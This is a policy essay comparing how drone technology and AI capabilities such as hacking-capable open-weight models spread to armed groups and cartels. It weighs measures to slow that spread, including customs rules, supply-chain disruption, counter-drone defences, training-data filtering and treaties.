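Armed groups can avoid the cost of training a model if somebody else publishes its weights. Pilz and colleagues call publication irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. An armed group therefore gains access to a capability suddenly, on the day of a release. The slow fall in training costs matters mainly because it increases the number of developers who could release such a model.

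The continuing lead gives more protection in some tasks than in others. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements made little difference. Homing in on a parked lorry probably has a low ceiling too. Once cheap software does it reliably, an army with a much better model has little advantage at that task. A camouflaged tank protected by jammers is a harder target, so better software stays useful for longer.

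Cyber operations are closer to what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, in which success depends on being better than the opponent. A defender with a newer model may find a flaw before an attacker does, so even a small lead can be valuable. But Pilz and colleagues think some technologies, possibly including biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that even a superior model can't protect people.

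### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread and asks what society can do before they do. Toner distinguishes between policies that target the most advanced models at any given time and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner to attack a power grid. A government can track the few companies that make the most advanced models because these keep getting more expensive to train, but a fixed capability gets cheaper until anyone can have it.

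Nuclear weapons are different because they depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors there could at first watch a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

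Toner therefore recommends using the time before a dangerous capability becomes common, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee that the capability is coming and ends when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability earlier or delaying its spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar proposal in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, urging governments to reduce the harm a capability does at a given level of diffusion as well as trying to limit its spread.

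The buffer can be longer or shorter than the open-weight gap. If a company discovers a capability in private and tells the people at risk, they get more time to prepare than the gap in Raschka's figures, but they get none if nobody tests for the capability until an open-weight model has it. Toner also worries that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

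Events in 2026 tested the idea for cyber operations. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability, and warned that others would soon have the same capabilities. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that the Five Eyes intelligence partners, led by the United States and Britain, called in June for a response from the whole of society. The weights of GLM-5.3 were public less than six months after Mythos was announced. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that this model reached the level that had caused the alarm.

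More than a month after the release, Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been open in April. Then a rush of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacks increased. Some people called this "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders also use AI to look for flaws. Lambert also does not show that GLM-5.3 was behind the hacks.

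Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Fixing flaws is one of the most obvious ways to use an adaptation buffer, but here each published fix helped to reveal a flaw in computers that had not yet received it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, and Lambert stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

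Almost three years passed between Ukraine's first FPV strike and the first known cartel FPV drone. If open-weight models keep following closed ones within a few months, governments may have much less time to prepare for some AI capabilities.

### The case that AI will spread faster than drones

Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a group has to replace every drone it crashes, and China could cut off Myanmar's rebels by closing the border to drone parts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as happened with GLM-5.3, armed groups almost everywhere can download them the same day without a smuggler, and a group that loses its laptop can download them again.

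Skill can also be built into an AI model, whereas a drone unit can lose its skill when its best pilot dies. An AI agent that can attack a network does much of the hacking itself, so its user may never need to acquire the tacit knowledge that slowed down the laser builders. This is a much larger change than a better manual, and cheap drones have had no close equivalent, except perhaps the software that keeps them steady.

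AI models also improve without any effort from the groups that misuse them, much as consumer drones did. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues point out that early drones were too expensive, unreliable or complicated for most groups until manufacturers fixed these problems for ordinary customers. AI companies are doing the same, but faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

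Finally, unlike a drone, AI can help people learn to use it. A beginner who can't install one model can ask another for help. Fishman argues that raising the abilities of the least skilled people is as revolutionary as extending those of the most skilled. If so, the number of groups that can do something useful with AI could grow much faster than the number of good drone pilots did.

### The case that AI will spread more slowly than drones

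Cheap drones needed very few scarce inputs. A group could buy one in a shop, add an explosive it already knew how to make, and attack a post a few kilometres away. Groups already needed a way to hit the enemy from a distance, and the drone gave them one. Most of the AI capabilities discussed here also need something the group can't buy or download, such as realistic images, inside information, or dozens of drones to test.

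Access to a technology also does not guarantee its use, as the long history of free autopilots suggests. Fishman recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was still using web forums when social media was obviously taking over, and says the group and its associates began using social media seriously about three years later. Social media was free, easy to use and well suited to propaganda, so more demanding technologies could take longer to adopt.

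Forecasts of how soon armed groups would use AI have already been too early. In November 2019, Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues expected these groups to use AI in all aspects of their operations, including recruitment, finance, surveillance and attack planning, and discussed which uses were likely within five years. That period ended in 2024, and since then there has been good evidence of armed groups using AI for propaganda but very little of them using it in attacks. A Hudson Institute article criticises the assumption that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully while governments are always slow.

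Governments and companies can use the same tools, and usually have better ones. CSIS expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism as well as terrorism. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to defend itself during the July break-in. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who objects that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The objection is fair because a better model doesn't help a hospital that hasn't installed the latest updates.

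### Which case is stronger?

How well the spread of drones predicts the spread of more advanced AI depends on whether the work is done on a computer. For cyber operations, AI capability will probably spread faster than drones did. Attackers can practice easily and see the results immediately, AI agents supply much of the skill, and the necessary models become public within months. Criminal groups also have a financial motive to acquire the capability.

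The spread of drones probably overstates how quickly AI-coordinated drones will spread, since the hardware and testing remain expensive however good the software gets. Language models for analysis and planning will spread very widely, but the benefit may be modest for groups that lack good information about their targets. Homing falls somewhere between the two, because coding models help with the engineering but not with the test flights.

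This judgement could easily be wrong, because the evidence about armed groups comes mostly from the years before AI agents became good at long tasks. The signs below would help settle it. Their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but without them almost any event could seem to confirm either case.

| What to watch | AI is spreading faster than drones did if | AI is spreading more slowly if |
|---|---|---|
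| Homing on armed groups' drones | By the end of 2028, investigators recover one that a group without a sponsor put together from public software | By then, only groups with a sponsor or captured weapons have it |
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Investigators trace serious attacks to people with no history of hacking, within a year of the release of the model they used | States and experienced criminals remain responsible for nearly all of them |
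| Open-weight gap on private tests | It falls below four months | It stays at eight months or more |
| Models on a gaming card | They stay within a year of the best models | They fall 18 months or more behind |
| Trials with beginners | The newest models help most of them to complete practical work | The models still help mainly with work on a screen |
| Seized phones and laptops | Court files show armed groups using models to analyse surveillance or plan attacks | They show only propaganda, translation and fraud |

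The first two signs matter most because they concern what groups do rather than what they could download. One case would not be enough, since one gifted engineer can make a group look more capable than its rivals. Two or three unconnected groups doing the same thing within a year would be much more convincing.

Seized devices may provide the earliest evidence, but a court file that doesn't mention AI will mean little unless investigators say they checked for it.

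## What could slow the spread?

The two clearest declines in drone attacks by armed groups came when the Islamic State (IS) lost its cities and when Myanmar's army began jamming the resistance's drones. Both happened without anyone first removing the instructions from the internet. Removing them could still reduce attacks in ways that are hard to measure, because a government can count attacks but not the people who gave up on learning. The two cases suggest judging each measure by what it takes away from a group and how easily the group could replace it.

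### Messaging apps and file hosts

File hosts can delete a manual within minutes of a report, and these deletions have already pushed one IS publisher towards private contact with readers. End-to-end encrypted services can't read the files their users exchange, so Sangwan suggests that these companies look for patterns of behaviour, such as one person who keeps acting as the go-between, a group devoted to a narrow technical subject, and talk of files that never appear in public.

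Many drone racing clubs' chats would match that description, because they have a narrow subject and often one patient member who sends everyone the files they need. Sangwan accepts that none of these signs is conclusive on its own. To look for them, a company would also have to keep more records of who talks to whom, which is a serious risk for journalists and dissidents. Myanmar's resistance drone builders also learned in chat groups like these, so a company that applied the rule evenly would have cut them off along with the jihadists.

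Sangwan also makes a much cheaper suggestion, which is that storage companies could watch for accounts that repeatedly upload the covers of the IS drone manuals. The covers still circulate widely, and hobbyists have no reason to upload them repeatedly, although researchers do. The idea is promising but untested, since Sangwan gives no example of a cover that led investigators to a private group.

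### Hobbyists as a source of tips

Automatic monitoring of hobby forums would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose ten of the 80,000 members in the largest enthusiasts' community were planning an attack, and a program flagged nine of them but also wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the other members. Police would receive the names of about 800 innocent people along with those of the nine planning an attack.

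An experienced moderator could probably do better by asking a few questions. Peterson and Chambers also think closer contact with hobbyists would help investigators, because hobbyists could show them how far a typical home project is from a usable weapon. Police might then be less likely to mistake a teenager's clumsy build for an imminent attack, or to overlook a competent build.

Sangwan also wants flight-software developers to notice repeated questions about payload capacity and repeated attempts to modify firmware. But farmers who spray crops also ask about payloads, and many hobbyists enjoy modifying firmware. If members believe that their forum reports them, they may move to private chats, where moderators would not see worrying questions. Cooperation therefore works best when hobbyists decide for themselves what is worth reporting. No such tip is publicly known to have stopped a drone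 plot.

### Screening volunteers and keeping track of veterans

Ukraine could check foreign volunteers' fingerprints against records in their home countries, and keep them out of drone training until the results come back. Keeping out even one infiltrator could help a lot, because one graduate could teach a whole cartel unit. UNMAS's *Sistemas de aeronaves no tripuladas (UAS) con cargas explosivas* (2026), the Spanish edition of its study of Colombia, describes the training that infiltrators reportedly wanted. The training covers building drones, using them tactically, resisting electronic warfare and coordinating in battle, which is much of what the IS manuals leave out.

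Ukraine's best-known measure is the reported investigation of suspected cartel members in the International Legion, which has produced no public findings. Stricter checks would delay volunteers whom Ukraine badly needs. Bensman proposes withholding American aid until Ukraine expels cartel members, but this would weaken an entire army over a problem of unknown size.

Screening can't catch a volunteer who enlists in good faith and accepts a cartel's money after going home. Latin American governments could ask Ukraine for the names of returning drone pilots and keep in touch with them. Doing so would put people who have committed no crime under suspicion, and some would avoid registering. Offering them jobs might work better than surveillance, since armies and farms in the region also need drone pilots. No public evidence shows that either approach has kept a pilot out of a cartel.

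### Parts, bulk orders and customs

Cartels buy drones much as a company buys supplies. *M-SCOR UAS* (Doctor, Elson and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at NCITE, describes how they do it by adapting the Supply Chain Operations Reference, a model companies use to manage their suppliers. The model has four core processes (Source, Make, Deliver and Return) and two that support them (Plan and Enable). The interventions and costs in the table are illustrative.

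| Process | What a cartel does | Where a government could step in | Who else could suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides which drones it needs | Use informants and seized phones | Few people |
| Source | Buys or steals drones and parts | Ask sellers to report suspicious repeat orders | Farmers, film crews, drone shops |
| Make | Builds and modifies drones | Raid workshops | Ordinary repair shops |
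| Deliver | Moves drones to its pilots | Inspect parcels and cargo | Anyone waiting for a parcel |
| Return | Recovers drones and parts for reuse | Collect wreckage first | Few people |
| Enable | Provides money, training and staff | Trace payments and recruiters | Veterans and flying instructors |

*Identifying and Characterizing Cartel Drone Supply Chain Pathways* (Doctor and Elson, 2026) recommends targeting networks rather than goods, because drones and most of their components are legal and have many lawful uses. Police would look for what a cartel relies on repeatedly, such as a trusted buyer, a technician, a parcel route or a regular order. Elson said at NCITE's February 2026 webinar that the aim was to "disrupt the systems that make it repeatable, not just the drone itself".

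This is a sensible way to choose targets, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces attacks. According to NCITE's *How could terrorists use drones to cause harm?*, the centre is using synthetic data to refine its assessment tool for American customs analysts. The project's plan, *Mapping and Disrupting Emerging Illicit UAS Supply Chains* (Doctor and Elson, 2025), also included a prototype tool for attributing drone code. If the tool works, it could help determine whether two groups' software has a common origin, which is now mostly guesswork.

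China's export restrictions, which left Myanmar's resistance short of drones and parts, are the best evidence that controls on goods can hurt an armed group. But China makes most of these drones and controls a border the rebels depended on. Mexico and Colombia import their drones, so they have to rely on customs officers.

Colombia tightened its customs rules for drones on 11 January 2026. Comisión Fílmica de Colombia's *Consulte la nueva resolución sobre el ingreso de drones al territorio nacional* (2026), a notice for film-makers, explains that importers must now declare drones and parts in advance. Importers may bring them in only through Bogotá's main airport or the ports of the Cartagena customs district, and may not use post or express delivery. Travellers must declare any drone they carry.

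*Por medio de la cual se dictan disposiciones relativas a la restricción* (2025), the public draft of the rule by Colombia's tax and customs authority, DIAN, cites 162 drone attacks on the security forces in seven months as its justification. DIAN wrote "not applicable" under economic impact, which is hard to believe when the rule stops a farmer in Nariño from ordering a spare part from abroad by post. The draft covers only complete drones and parts in a single tariff category. General-purpose electronics usually fall under other categories, so the rule probably misses much of what a workshop needs.

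Attacks have kept rising since then. They might have risen faster without the rule, and groups may still be flying drones they bought earlier.

Colombia's Congress has also considered broader controls. In March, its official gazette, Gaceta del Congreso (2026), published a favourable committee report on a bill covering the import, manufacture, sale, registration and use of drones. A text in the gazette of 4 August would create a national drone registry. Registration helps police trace a careless owner, but Brookings expects criminals to copy a lawful drone's electronic identity, hack the registry, or bribe and threaten the officials who run it.

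Mexico has relied more on criminal law. Diario Oficial's *DECRETO por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2024) set prison terms of 10 to 20 years for drone attacks, and 5 to 10 years for importing, building, buying or adapting a drone to carry explosives, weapons or drugs. The second offence lets prosecutors charge a technician or buyer before an attack, but does not apply to ordinary owners, because the purpose is part of the crime. Such a law only helps if police can find the workshop and witnesses are not too afraid to testify.

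Paterson and Khalil report that in December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission put the drone manufacturer DJI on a list that bars the sale of its new products in the country. This also hurts American police and rescue services, which rely on DJI drones, while cartels can still buy them in Mexico.

### Code, data and model weights

Restrictions on publication do most good before the first release, so they come too late for open-source flight software.

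Paterson and Khalil propose a narrower measure for 3D printing, a shared international database of prohibited drone-part designs. File-sharing sites and the software inside printers could block those designs. Companies have already built such filters for guns, and Thingiverse, the largest site for printable designs, scans uploads for gun designs. Guns are an easier case, though, because many governments also ban the finished object. Mexico's 2025 firearms reform, as summarised by Ibero, a Mexican university, bans owning or carrying a 3D-printed gun. Many printed drone parts have innocent uses, and Paterson and Khalil warn that excessive rules would alienate hobbyists. Listing only parts that have no use except in weapons would avoid most of that problem, but a builder could still evade the filter by slightly changing a design.

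Labelled images of military targets are a better candidate for secrecy, because few civilian products need pictures of camouflaged vehicles. But an army cannot keep a model secret once the model is on thousands of drones. Ukrainian experts examined one Russian drone's code and learned what it was programmed to find, and an armed group with a good engineer might copy a model from wreckage.

The developer of any AI model can leave dangerous material out of its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights became public in November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

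The model therefore failed twice as often as it otherwise would have, but it kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the older version. Much of its hacking ability presumably comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing material back in, though this takes data and skill. Defenders lose some help too, since they use the same models to find flaws in their own systems.

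The same method would do even less about drones, because a technician connecting a camera, a navigation program and a flight controller needs ordinary programming and robotics. A developer can't remove those subjects without ruining the model for everyone else.

### Jammers, lasers and geofences

Defences work even against a group that already has the drones and the skill. Jamming in Myanmar is the strongest example. But jamming can bring drones down on homes, and UNMAS warns that the jammers Colombia wants to buy can disrupt civilian communications. Jamming also fails against fibre-optic drones, which had reached Mexico by 2026.

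Other defences also have limits. Paterson and Khalil explain that each system protects only a small area, that radio detectors can struggle with home-built drones, and that radar may miss small ones. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* describes an October 2025 exercise in North Dakota that simulated small armed drones attacking people leaving a university hockey game. The exercise showed how such an attack could overwhelm local, state and federal responders. CSIS notes that Latin America's criminal drones are less sophisticated than Ukraine's, but may be harder to defend against because the criminals are more dispersed.

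Governments can't protect everywhere, and they don't always choose the places with the most attacks. Mexico's defence secretary said in 2026 that the country had put 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border, according to Amaya. David Mora of the International Crisis Group told Amaya that most reports of drones come from inside Mexico, particularly Sinaloa. The border systems may reassure Washington, but they won't help villages far from the border, in states such as Michoacán.

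El Cronista reports that Colombia's national anti-drone shield will cost more than 6.3 trillion pesos, including almost a trillion for a first phase in 2026. It is too early to judge the results.

The United States has mostly given the authorities more powers. Paterson and Khalil list a 2025 executive order on flights over critical infrastructure, a joint task force that buys and coordinates defences, and the Safer Skies Act of December 2025, which lets state and local police protect certain sites from drones. In 2026, American forces used a laser near the Texas border to shoot down three drones that they linked to cartels. An earlier laser test near El Paso halted civilian air traffic for hours. Catching a drone in a net avoids much of this danger and preserves evidence, but Brookings calls it by far the most difficult and expensive method.

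Manufacturers can build some protection into drones. Geofencing stops a drone from entering restricted areas, and Remote ID broadcasts its identity and position. Users can disable both, and a home-built drone may have neither. Their main value is that if most lawful drones identify themselves, guards can concentrate on those that don't. DJI weakened this approach in November 2025, when it announced that it would replace its hard geofences with warnings. Paterson and Khalil want large markets to agree on common safety standards and refuse entry to drones that don't meet them.

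Some governments fight back with their own armed drones, which harms far more people. Amaya cites a Human Rights Watch count of at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations by Haiti's security forces in less than a year. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to any criminal group.

### What rules for states can do

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks are part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a deal. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the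 United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding.

Even a binding treaty would have little direct effect on armed groups. In a civil war, the convention's rules can apply to rebels as well as to the government, but no inspector will visit a rebel workshop. A cartel may not legally count as a party to a war. Landmine bans tend to have the same weakness. Colombia joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and destroyed its army's stocks, but armed groups there make their own. UNMAS reports that the number of mine victims in the country rose from 93 in 2016 to 153 in 2024.

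A treaty could still slow the spread indirectly. States might agree not to give autonomous weapons to armed groups, to keep records of the weapons they export, and to protect the software on drones that may fall into enemy hands. If a treaty also reduced the number of these weapons on the battlefield, others would have fewer to capture or copy. These effects depend on the biggest producers taking part, but those countries are the most opposed to binding rules. Some observers want states to negotiate outside the convention, so that no single country has a veto. The landmine treaty came about that way, but the United States and Russia never joined.

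### Restrict knowledge, or supplies?

One argument for restricting knowledge is that a copied file, unlike a drone, can't be used up or recalled. Restrictions also most easily stop the least committed people, who include many potential lone attackers. The argument is strongest for AI models, because they supply much of the skill that users would otherwise need.

People who favour working on supply chains and defences answer that most knowledge about drones is already public, and that Myanmar's rebels lost much of their advantage while keeping all of that knowledge. Toner makes a similar argument for using an adaptation buffer to prepare for dangerous AI.

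A single leak or company release can make a secret public for good, but customs officers and jammers can miss many drones and still be useful, because an armed group loses money and time with every drone they stop. For cheap drones, most of the effort should therefore go into disrupting supply networks and building defences. Secrecy makes more sense for things that few people have and nobody has published, such as an army's labelled images, a finished homing system or the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking.
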